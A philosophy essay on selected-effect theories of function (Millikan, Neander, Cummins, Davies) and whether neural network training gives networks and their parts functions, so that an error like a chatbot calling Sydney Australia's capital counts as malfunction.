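# Selected-Effect Functions and Neural Networks: Does Training Fix What a Model Is For?

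## What a function is, and how a neural network is trained

A thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. Philosophers of biology have argued for half a century about where functions come from, mostly with organs in mind. One group of theories, called selected-effect theories, ties a thing's function to the history that explains why the thing exists. Neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, also have a history. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, shapes their inner workings step by step until their outputs score well. Philosophers disagree about whether this process gives a network functions in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping. The answer matters in practice because it bears on whether a network that gets something wrong has malfunctioned.

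Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". The capital is Canberra, so the answer is false, but it is less clear what kind of failure this is. Perhaps the chatbot has broken down, as a heart does when it stops pumping. Perhaps it did exactly what training shaped it to do, which was to continue text as people write it, and people do write that Sydney is the capital. Or perhaps it failed only to do something its makers wanted, and did not fail by any standard of its own.

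The case is an illustration, not a report of how chatbots usually behave. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, already answers Canberra in a transcript in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024). Still, this kind of mistake is realistic. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a test using multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more famous than the right one. In every model family, correct answers were associated with less popular choices, with average correlations between −0.76 and −0.95. But the test's design creates much of that correlation, because a model can only get a question wrong by choosing a more famous option. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often fame misleads a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives lower bounds on a model's error rate and argues that even with error-free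 training text, the usual training objectives would produce some falsehoods.

### Function and accident

The heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only pumping is its function, although the noise is useful because doctors diagnose by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996; 2026 revision) gives the similar example of noses, which happen to be convenient for holding up glasses but don't have that function.

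Saying that something has a function also seems to set a standard for it. If pumping is the heart's function, then the heart ought to pump, and one that cannot is defective. A heart that pumped well without making a sound would have nothing wrong with it. A malfunction is a failure to perform a function because of something wrong with the thing itself. Lungs that fail under water are not malfunctioning, because the water causes the failure. Something without a function cannot malfunction. A boulder that stops halfway down a hill has not malfunctioned, and neither has a program that strings words together at random and happens to print the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

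This is why the chatbot's false answer doesn't settle whether the chatbot is faulty. The answer is false because it doesn't match the world. Calling the chatbot faulty adds the claim that it ought to have produced a true answer, and we need to explain where that standard comes from.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually want a theory of function to be explanatory and to distinguish functions from accidental benefits and functioning from malfunctioning. Not everyone accepts all of these requirements, and the disagreement goes back to two papers from the 1970s.

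In a 1973 article, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, and pumping is a consequence of having a heart. Hearts also make noise, but that is not why they are there. Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions* (1993), judged that the article had "decisively re-oriented the functions debate" and that much of the later literature had been refining Wright's idea. Selected-effect theories refine that idea by replacing Wright's loose "because" with a history of selection among the thing's predecessors.

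Robert Cummins argued in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that a part's function explains how a larger system manages to do something. He denied that pointing to what hearts do can explain why vertebrates have them, because an organ's effects do not cause the organ to be there. On his definition, roughly, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to do G, if x can do F in s and the analysis adequately accounts for s's capacity to do G partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F. For example, the circulatory system can move food, oxygen and wastes around the body. The explanation of how it does so relies on the heart's capacity to pump, not on the noise the heart makes, so the heart functions as a pump.

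One could write an analysis in which the noise does matter, such as one of how the circulatory system produces its throbbing sound. Cummins anticipated this and replied that such an analysis has little point, because a big sound made of smaller sounds involves no interesting organization. Talk of functions makes more sense the simpler the parts are compared with what they achieve together, and Cummins accepted that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line.

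Cummins treated artifacts differently in the same paper. He allowed that an artifact's function can explain why a thing is present, because it gives the maker's reason for putting it there. For example, someone fixed the pointer on a sundial so that it would cast a shadow on the dial. But suppose a slab fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Cummins was inclined to say that the slab had a function because of its standard use, even though nobody put it there to cast a shadow.

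Wright's starting point and Cummins's differ most clearly in how they treat breakdown. Under Cummins's definition, a part's function must be something the part is capable of doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its chambers. If that heart cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life, it lacks that function rather than failing at it. Cummins denied that a theory of function must also be a theory of malfunction, so his definition alone cannot support the claim that the chatbot malfunctioned.

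### How training works

A neural network consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The pattern of connections and the weights together determine how the network turns an input into an output (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Engineers choose the pattern of connections. The weights typically start out random (Trott, *How a model got its weights*), and a network with random weights produces gibberish.

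A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Trott's example is the phrase "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the model did. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "sugar" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if the model gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Developers average the loss over many thousands of tokens at a time.

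Gradient descent then changes the weights. One update looks like this:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight grew a little. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and the minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.80, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, its new value is 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78, and this change alone lowers the loss by about 0.04. All the weights, often billions of them, change at once, and the process repeats with new text. Practical methods refine the formula but keep its basic idea. Training changes a single network that has no rivals competing with it, which is one reason philosophers dispute whether training is a form of selection.

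What the updates do to a network depends on what the loss measures, and developers change that from stage to stage. The first and largest stage is pre-training, on a huge collection of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as a quantity to maximize:

J(θ) = E[ Σ log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ]

In words, training adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in a text, based on the tokens before it, and makes the average of that sum over all the texts in the collection as large as possible. This is the loss from above with its sign reversed. The target is whatever token came next in the text, whether or not what the text says is true, so where an author has written something false, the model scores better by predicting the falsehood. Pre-training produces what developers call a base model, which continues text fluently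 but, as Millière and Buckner point out, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Fine-tuning turns the model into an assistant. Developers first continue training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this brings out and formats the model's existing abilities more than it teaches new ones. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt. Developers usually train a second, smaller model to predict which answer people will prefer, then update the chatbot to favor answers that score highly. At this stage, success means giving an answer that people like, rather than predicting the next token in a text.

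Using ratings as scores is already a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a reward then makes similar outputs more or less likely. Training aims to maximize the expected reward over the model's own outputs. The reward need not involve human taste, since a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. In a simplified version of one common method, suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and two attempts pass the check. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the six failures are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight had failed, every reward would have equaled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from them. This fits the remark in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that reinforcement learning cannot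 strengthen an attempt the model never makes.

Developers in 2026 still follow this general sequence, with variations. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 went through pre-training, then post-training and fine-tuning intended to produce an assistant that fits the values in a written "constitution". The company uses crowd workers to choose between outputs. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits improvements in that model's behavior to changes that range from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Automatic checks have replaced human ratings in some of this work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers used only programmatic checks in reinforcement learning, because every prompt allowed one and a model of human preferences would have added noise. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models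 for reasoning and multi-step tasks.

A newer stage comes between pre-training and the later stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it mid-training and describes it as training on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, heavy on mathematics and code. It is meant to instill habits, such as checking and backtracking, that reinforcement learning can later amplify. The guide cites an experiment in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, whose mid-training was rich in reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, which had no such stage. The effect of a late training stage thus depends heavily on what the model learned in earlier ones.

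So the phrase "what it was trained to do" can refer to more than one thing. The answer "Sydney" may match what people wrote in the pre-training text even though a careful rater would mark it down and an automatic check would reject it. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy," of concluding that because pre-training minimizes errors in next-token prediction, predicting tokens is all a language model does. Anyone who draws this conclusion overlooks the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

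### The network, its parts and its outputs

People who ask what a model is for may mean the whole network, one of its components, or a single output. Answering the question for one of these does not answer it for the others.

A whole network usually has several candidate functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if the company trained it to predict the next token. But *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that the training objective may differ from the deployment objective, and that both may differ from what the institution wants and what users intend. It adds that an artifact can malfunction relative to someone's intention while still operating according to its actual structure, which is one fair description of the chatbot that answers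 "Sydney".

It is harder to say what a model's components are for, since no engineer designed them one by one. Trott and a collaborator studied how attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens, help small models determine the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In one layer of a very small model, two of the four heads linked the ambiguous word to the word that disambiguates it. They began to do so at the same point in training that the model got better at telling the meanings apart. When the researchers disabled heads of this kind, performance dropped more than when they disabled heads at random. Trott declined to conclude that these are "disambiguation heads", because further tests suggested that in the smaller models such heads do something simpler, perhaps just attending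 to the previous word. Researchers can learn what a head contributes now by disabling it, but whether the head is *for* disambiguating, for attending to the previous word, or for nothing in particular depends on what makes something a function.

The chatbot may never have produced that exact reply before, in which case the reply has no predecessors whose success could explain it. If the word "Sydney" is for anything, such as informing the user, it presumably gets that function from the mechanism that produced it or from the people who built or consulted the chatbot. A bad output also doesn't necessarily mean that a part is faulty, since a straight stick in water looks bent even to a healthy eye.

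Philosophers give three main answers about where such functions come from. The historical answer is that a network, or a part of it, is for whatever explains, through training, why it came to be as it is. The intention answer is that it is for whatever its designers, deployers or users mean it to do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, for example, holds that programmers design a language model to yield true sentences relevant to particular queries. The present-working answer is that it is for whatever it now contributes to a capacity of the system containing it, regardless of how it got there.

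## The selected-effect theory of function and malfunction

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the historical answer into the selected-effect theory in the 1980s. Millikan's main statement of the theory, her book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), covers tools, words and customs as well as organs. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) is about biology.

The definition relies on a distinction between a type, such as the vertebrate heart, and its tokens, which are the individual hearts in individual animals. Put simply, a token has the function F if it meets three conditions:

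1. Earlier tokens of its type did F.
2. Their doing F helps explain why the present token exists.
3. The explanation runs through selection: tokens that did F spread at the expense of rivals that did not do F, or did it less well, and they spread because they did F.

The hearts of a person's ancestors pumped blood, so pumping meets the first condition, whatever the person's own heart does today. But Wright's formula required the thing itself to produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that it is unclear how anything could malfunction on that formula. Later theorists dropped the requirement.

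The second condition also holds. Ancestors whose hearts pumped lived long enough to have offspring, and the offspring inherited the genes for building such hearts. Cummins had rejected explanations of this kind and credited the organism's genetic program instead. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, replied that "nothing has a single cause." If selection favored a trait for some effect, that effect determined whether at least some ancestors survived or reproduced. The pumping of ancestral hearts is therefore among the causes of the ancestors' descendants and their hearts.

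The third condition is needed because Wright's "because" covers too many cases. If a man grips a live pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip lets the current flow and the current maintains his grip, yet the grip's function is not to conduct electricity. Similarly, rain fills lakes, lakes feed clouds and clouds bring more rain, so each stage helps to produce later stages of the same kind. Millikan excludes such cases by requiring a contrast between items that had the trait and items that lacked it. Hearts meet this requirement because animals whose hearts pumped well competed with animals whose hearts pumped badly, but clouds were never selected over other clouds for making rain.

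Neander's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is more specific. She defines a part's function as whatever parts of that type did that both raised the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes through their own offspring or through relatives) and caused natural selection to favor the genotype that produces the part.

Critics asked how William Harvey could have discovered what the heart is for two centuries before Darwin described natural selection. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, answered that she was offering an account of what functions turn out to be, not an analysis of what people mean by "function". Chemists gave the same kind of account when they found that water, which people could already recognize, is H2O. Neander thought it a mistake to defend the theory by rejecting conceptual analysis, and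 she defended it as an analysis of the concept biologists use. Harvey can be right about the heart on either approach, because what hearts do for living animals is good evidence of what they did for those animals' ancestors.

### Selection for and selection of

The heart's thumping noise meets only part of the test. Ancestral hearts thumped, and animals with thumping hearts left descendants, but the thumping was not the reason they did. Elliott Sober illustrated this difference with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984).

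The toy is a closed cylinder with several shelves inside, each with smaller holes than the shelf above. The balls inside come in different sizes, each size has its own color, and the smallest balls are green. When a child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom. Sober described this as selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size lets it fall through the holes and its color has no effect.

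We can tell which property determines where a ball ends up by changing one property and keeping the other fixed. Small balls painted red would still reach the bottom, and a large green ball would stay at the top. Similarly, a silent heart that pumped would have kept an ancestor alive, but a noisy heart that didn't pump would not have. There was therefore selection for pumping, and the noise is a by-product. However, the toy only sorts balls that already exist, whereas natural selection works through reproduction. Some later versions of the theory drop the requirement of reproduction.

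Even with by-products set aside, there may be more than one way to describe what selection favored. Millikan takes an example from Sober's book, in which fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations develop thicker skins. A thick skin would keep out cold just as well, although cold played no part in its selection. The skin's function could therefore be described as protection against heat or as insulation. Sober chose insulation and Millikan agrees, because the skin prevents heat exchange in the same way whether the surroundings are hot or cold. Her rule is to describe a function as generally as the explanation of how it works allows. By the same rule, the canals of the inner ear are for keeping people upright in a gravitational field, not just in one as strong as the Earth's, so a person walking on the moon is not putting them to a new use. The rule gives a definite answer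 in these cases, but Millikan defends it as the only reasonable way to describe the facts and does not derive it from the history of the flies.

A trait also usually has more than one function. The heart contracts, which moves blood, which brings oxygen to the organs, which keeps the animal alive. Each effect helped the animal's ancestors by causing the next, and Millikan counts every effect in the series as a function of the heart.

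### Direct and derived functions

The definition so far seems to exclude anything new. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose angle indicates the direction of the nectar, and the other bees fly that way. If nectar has never before lain in exactly that direction from a hive, no bee has danced exactly that dance before, so the dance has no earlier tokens whose success could explain it.

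Millikan allows two ways of having a function. A thing has the direct proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists because they did F. Hearts have direct proper functions. A thing has the derived proper function of doing F if it is produced by a device whose own function is to bring about F by making things of that sort. The bee's dance, for example, gets its function from the mechanism that produces dances, which has a long history.

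Derived functions depend on mechanisms whose function is to produce a relation rather than a fixed result. Millikan's standard example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, so when the animal sits on something brown, the mechanism's function for the time being is to make the skin brown. The brown color then has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism hides the animal by producing that color. The example assumes that the color change serves as camouflage, though Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that it may also, or instead, be a social signal.

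Roloff's general rule applies to a maker that has two functions and performs the second by performing the first, which is to produce a certain item. If the maker produces the item in roughly the way its own ancestors did when they succeeded, the item acquires the second function. So if the nectar lies to the southeast, the bee's dance has the function of sending other bees southeast, even if no dance has had that function before.

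Learning works in the same way on this view. A young sea otter learns what to eat from its mother, and Millikan supposes that the function of the mechanism responsible is to make the pup eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the pup acquires an internal state whose function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalones, the pup acquires a state with a different function. According to Roloff, a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever a person has just encountered could also give someone a concept with the function of collecting information about democracy, even though no such concept played a role in human evolution.

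The theory also covers tools. Human purposes get derived functions from the mechanisms that form them, and artifacts get their functions from the purposes of their makers. So for Millikan, a can opener built on a completely new principle is for opening cans even if it has never managed to open one. She agrees with the ordinary view that a tool's purpose comes from its maker, but she also holds that the maker's purposes have a historical explanation.

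The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that this is cumbersome. In a passage Roloff quotes, he complains that Millikan first denies direct functions to things that do not reproduce, then adds a second category to give them "functions of a lesser rank". Garson would rather extend the core theory to cover these things. Roloff replies that derived functions already follow from the theory. If selection favored the pigment mechanism for matching backgrounds, then on a brown background the mechanism is supposed to produce brown.

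The reply works well for the chameleon and the bee. It is less secure for concepts, because it depends on people having a learning mechanism with such a general function, and Roloff says only that this is plausible. Roloff also accepts the limit, shared by all selected-effect theories, that when a mutation first produces a trait, neither the trait nor its products have a function.

### Malfunction, mismatch and rare success

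The heart with a hole in its septum lacks its function under Cummins's definition. On the selected-effect theory, it has the function but fails to perform it. The heart grew from genes inherited from ancestors whose hearts pumped, and the hole does not change that history. It counts as a heart because of its descent, not because of what it can do now. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, explain that a trait's function depends entirely on its history, while its ability to perform the function depends entirely on its current structure and dynamics. A trait can therefore have a function that it is unable to perform.

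Millikan argues that resembling hearts that work is not enough to make a defective heart a heart, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. What typical members of a category do does not determine their function, either. A mating display is for attracting a mate, even though the typical display may well fail to attract one.

When a selected-effect theorist says that a heart is "supposed to" pump, the theorist is describing the heart's history, not making a recommendation. One can say that a tapeworm's hooks are for gripping its host's gut without wanting the tapeworm to thrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that advocates of the theory may all agree that no claim about what anyone ought to do follows from a claim about function alone.

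A trait can also fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, yet fertilizing eggs is what sperm are for, because the few that succeeded in the past are the reason sperm exist today. A sperm that swims well and never meets an egg has not malfunctioned. Millikan describes another case, in which a human infant who falls into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. She thinks selection may well have favored this reaction, in humans or in a wider group of animals. She sees no reason to deny that the reaction has a purpose, even though it hardly ever serves that purpose in the modern world.

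In other cases a sound mechanism fails because its surroundings have changed. Millikan mentions the gray squirrel, which flees in zigzags. This helps it escape heavier predators but works badly against cars. A squirrel run over while zigzagging may have had nothing wrong with it. Its failure to escape is a mismatch rather than a malfunction, because selection favored the behavior under conditions unlike those on the road.

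Telling the two apart requires knowing which conditions count as normal. Millikan argues that these cannot simply be average conditions. If someone threw every mouse except one, named Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in outer space, and Amos's disposition "under normal conditions" would mainly be to explode. Normal conditions also cannot be the best possible ones, since those would include a world without cats. She concludes that they must be something like the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive.

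This suggests testing a failure by asking whether the thing would work if those conditions returned. The lungs that fail under water would work in air, but diseased lungs would not. Millikan counts both as failures to function properly. Neander calls only the second kind "dysfunctional", and this report uses "malfunction" in the same way.

### Signals that are false

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that derive what an internal state or signal represents from its function. One of its main attractions is that it allows for error. If a mental state simply represented whatever caused it, every would-be mistake would be a correct representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For example, a person might see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Since paper caused the state, the state would represent cats or crumpled paper, so it would be correct.

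Millikan avoids this result by looking at how others use a signal. When a beaver senses danger it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers hear the splash and dive for cover. On Millikan's account, the splash represents danger because danger had to be present for diving at the sound to help earlier beavers survive. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, adds that this makes the content more specific, so that the splash means danger and not just "big thing".

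If a beaver slaps the water because a harmless log drifts past, the splash still represents danger. Its meaning comes from those earlier occasions, so it is false when there is no danger.

A beaver's tail splash has the function of warning of danger even if false alarms are common. A needless dive does a beaver little harm, but ignoring a real predator could get it killed, so selection can favor beavers that splash at the slightest provocation. On Millikan's theory, a representation must have matched the world often enough to benefit those who used it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it need not be reliable.

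Garson and Papineau say that a representational error involves a trait's failure to perform its biological function. But not every such error is a malfunction. The beaver that splashed at the log may have sharp senses and a healthy brain, and its alarm system may be as easily triggered as those that kept its ancestors alive. In that case, the splash failed to perform its function of getting other beavers out of danger, but the beaver was not defective.

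### Davies's objection to malfunction

The account of malfunction depends on counting a defective heart as a token of the same type as the hearts that pumped. Paul Sheldon Davies denied that selected-effect theorists are entitled to do this. In *Malfunctions* (2000), he described the claim that a diseased or damaged token keeps its function as a "persistent boast" of the historical approach.

Davies starts from the fact that historical theories define functional types by success in selection. The hearts that succeeded could pump. If that ability defines the type, a heart that cannot pump falls outside it and has no function to fail at, so it cannot malfunction. He was prepared to accept this consequence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think biology can do without a naturalistic notion of malfunction.

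The best reply is that a type lasted because earlier members succeeded, but an item can belong to the type without succeeding. Someone can owe her existence to her ancestors' skill at sailing without being able to sail. Likewise, a heart that can't pump still belongs with the hearts that pumped because it descends from them. Some recent writers include descent in the definition of function. *A domino theory of disease*, for example, defines a trait's function by what items in its lineage did, whereas Neander referred to items of its type.

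A related worry is that the definition is circular, since a trait's function and its type each seem to be needed to identify the other. Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg answered this in 2012 with a procedure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. First, one traces a trait's lineage through the mechanisms of inheritance, which doesn't require knowing what the trait is for. Then one divides the lineage where selection for a given effect began or stopped. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that were selected for flight, but that selection ended long ago, so a flipper does not count as a malfunctioning wing.

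Davies's argument therefore succeeds only against a theorist who sorts tokens into types by what they can do. It does show that the word "type" in the first condition needs explaining. Descent can explain it, but does not draw a perfectly sharp boundary, since a lump of tissue might be so badly malformed that it is unclear whether it is a heart. Millikan says that only devices "malformed" in a carefully defined sense keep their functions. She accepts some vague boundaries, on the grounds that divisions in nature are seldom clean.

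### The objection that functions are causes

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, accept that some selected-effect theories can explain malfunction. They object that these theories locate functions in the results of natural selection instead of in the work organisms do to stay alive.

Two of García-Valdecasas and Deacon's four objections concern a "bare" version of the theory, in which a trait has a function as long as organisms reliably pass it on. Animals pass on the red color of heart muscle along with its ability to pump, so redness would have a function too. Crooked wisdom teeth, which can occur in about a quarter of modern humans, would also count as functional. These are good objections to the bare version, but Sober's distinction already deals with them, since there was selection of red hearts but not selection for redness. García-Valdecasas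 and Deacon acknowledge that stronger versions emphasize selection for a trait. In 1998, Buller thought the bare wording was probably only shorthand for the stronger theory, and he quoted fuller definitions by Neander and Millikan in support.

The remaining two objections apply to every version of the theory. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that natural selection does no physical work. They compare it to a sieve, which lets some things through and stops others but produces nothing. Organisms do the work when they pump blood, build organs and produce more offspring than will survive, and selection presupposes all of this. Their second objection is that the theory leads to a vicious regress. If an effect counts as functional only because of an earlier selected effect, that earlier effect needs a still earlier one, and the theory never reaches the original source of the function.

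Selected-effect theorists can agree that selection is like a sieve, because their definition refers to the physical work of pumping that ancestral hearts did and doesn't require selection itself to move blood. The definition also avoids the regress, because its first condition requires only that earlier tokens *did* F, not that F was already their function. The first tissue that pumped had no function, but its pumping could explain why later hearts exist.

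A heart's history does not help it to pump. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) accepted that selected functions lack this causal power, but argued that they still play a part when physiologists explain how bodies work. Millikan helps to show why by pointing out that a physical object does not itself indicate which changes in it are normal operation and which are damage. A physiologist who describes how the heart works is describing a heart in working order, and so needs a way to tell working order from disease.

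García-Valdecasas and Deacon also point out that selection often eliminates useful traits when better ones appear. They say the simple precursors of modern eyes were functional, although more efficient eyes replaced them. The theory can allow for this, because if a simple eye spread by serving its owners better than something simpler, it had a function during that time, even if it was later replaced.

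A brand-new trait is a harder case. A mutation might give an animal an organ that saves its life, but on the selected-effect theory that organ would have no function in the first generation. García-Valdecasas and Deacon find this counterintuitive. A selected-effect theorist can say that the organ is useful, or that it has a function in Cummins's sense, but not that it is there because of what it does.

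García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose to define function by the work that an organism does from moment to moment against its tendency to break down. For example, a mammal constantly loses heat, and one can measure its heat production against that loss. They compare this to the velocity of a moving object, which has a definite value at each instant even though it is distance over time. Their proposal would give the new organ a function at once. But a stopped heart does no work, so the proposal would need something more to explain why pumping is still the heart's function. They believe their approach can do this, though they say it may need further analysis.

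## The view that training gives a network its functions

Neander's definition of function mentions genotypes and inclusive fitness, so it cannot apply to a neural network. Other versions of the selected-effect theory are more general, and several philosophers now argue that training is the right kind of history to give a network functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* calls this approach influential but argues instead for functions that come from design, deployment and use.

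Most of these philosophers want to know whether the states inside a language model represent cities and dogs, or only the words "city" and "dog". On a teleosemantic theory, the answer depends on the states' functions, so these philosophers first have to explain how anything inside a network could have a function.

### From the loss to a function

The argument starts with a single weight, whose value affects the network's outputs and therefore its loss. Gradient descent calculates this effect and adjusts the weight to lower the loss, so values that improve the predictions tend to replace values that worsen them. After enough updates, the network has its weights largely because of how they and the earlier values affected the loss. If the training text had been in Finnish instead of English, the network would have ended up with different weights, because different values would have lowered the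 loss.

This looks like the pattern the selected-effect theory requires. Some attention heads link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. Suppose that earlier versions of one such head made this link during training, that the link improved the model's predictions, and that the updates strengthened it for that reason. Then what the earlier versions did explains why the head is as it is now, and making the link is its function. The head would keep that function even if a hardware fault later scrambled its weights, so the damaged head would be malfunctioning.

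Trott found that such heads began to work just as the model got better at telling meanings apart. The argument depends on this kind of evidence, but the finding isn't conclusive, because something else the heads were doing at the time may have lowered the loss.

The argument also doesn't give every feature of a network a function. If a weight never affected the loss, its effects cannot explain why it has the value it has. Other features may be by-products of useful ones, as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping.

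In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply this reasoning to language models. They hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss, because configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive training. The crucial difference from evolution, in their view, is that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves each weight in the direction of lower loss. They think this does not matter to a teleosemantic theory, because in both cases an optimization process supplies a clear sense of a goal and of what counts as normal or abnormal pursuit of it.

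Their reply is brief but has some merit. The selected-effect theory explains why a trait spread or persisted, and leaves open where new variants come from. Hearts would still have spread because they pumped even if mutations had tended to improve pumping. However, the reply addresses only the direction of the changes, not the worry that a single network has no rivals for selection to act on.

### Learning as a source of functions

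The idea that learning can give things functions, as natural selection does, is older than today's neural networks. Fred Dretske developed it in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he tried to explain what makes a behavior an action. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and the red pellets taste good, so it comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state.

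Dretske's theory has three requirements for representation. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the surroundings, the system must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly *because* of the correlation. The bird's case meets all three. If the visual state had not correlated with red pellets, pecking in that state would not have brought food, and the bird would not have formed the habit. Learning has in effect made the state a cause of pecking because of what the state indicates. For Dretske, the state therefore comes to represent red pellets, instead of just carrying information about them.

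Butlin shows that an image classifier meets the same demands. AlexNet, a 2012 network that helped start the current era of AI, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigns each category a probability for a given picture, and gradient descent then adjusts its weights using the correct label. If a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, weights that lead from that pattern to the answer "panda" will tend to survive because of that correlation. Dretske would have resisted this conclusion. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks in his own book.

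A theory that bases functions on learning has to explain why learning matters. The example of the man gripping the live pole showed that a thing's persisting because of its effects isn't enough to give it a function. Butlin repeats a similar example from Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. If training resembled natural selection only in making things persist because of their effects, the leak would resemble natural selection just as much.

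Nicholas Shea's answer, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is to list the processes that count. He names three that can stabilize a way of behaving because of its results:

- Natural selection, which spreads a disposition to find food through a population because animals without it leave fewer descendants.
- Contribution to persistence, as when an individual animal that finds food survives, and its disposition to find food survives with it.
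- Learning from feedback, which strengthens a behavior when it leads to a good outcome.

According to Butlin, Shea includes learning because it is one of the ways nature produces complex systems that reliably bring about certain results, often by using representations. A leaking hose is not such a system, so Shea's list leaves out the leak. But the items on the list belong together only if we accept that this is the pattern worth picking out.

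Shea's account also helps specify what a behavior is for. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. The habit persisted because those things were usually flies, or usually food, not because they were small and black. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses this case to explain success. A frog that catches a small black thing that isn't food has failed, even though it did what it was disposed to do.

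Shea's list is attractive for language models because two of its three entries do not require ancestors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's account because a theory that derives content only from evolution will be hard to apply to systems that never evolved.

Butlin also argues that forms of learning have functions of their own, since either natural selection or a designer produced the mechanism that learns. He thinks this should make us more confident that what they produce is subject to a standard. The argument resembles Millikan's treatment of the chameleon, whose brown color gets its function from the mechanism that makes it. But it creates a problem for anyone who wants training alone to supply a network's functions. Engineers used gradient descent because they wanted something from it, so part of the support for functions in AlexNet comes from human intentions.

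### Functions without goals

Having a function is not the same as having a goal. A heart is for pumping blood, but it isn't trying to do anything. Butlin thinks AlexNet is like the heart in this respect. Sorting pictures is its function, yet it is not an agent, and he takes this as a sign that Dretske's theory of action demands too little. (Goldstein and Levinstein use "goal" more loosely, for whatever an optimization process favors.)

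Butlin says the difference lies in the training. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which each input comes with a correct output and the network's answer does not affect the next input. Labeling a picture "panda", for example, does not change which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action can change the system's next situation, and the feedback is a reward instead of the right answer. The system may therefore have to do something that brings no immediate reward to reach a situation where it can get more.

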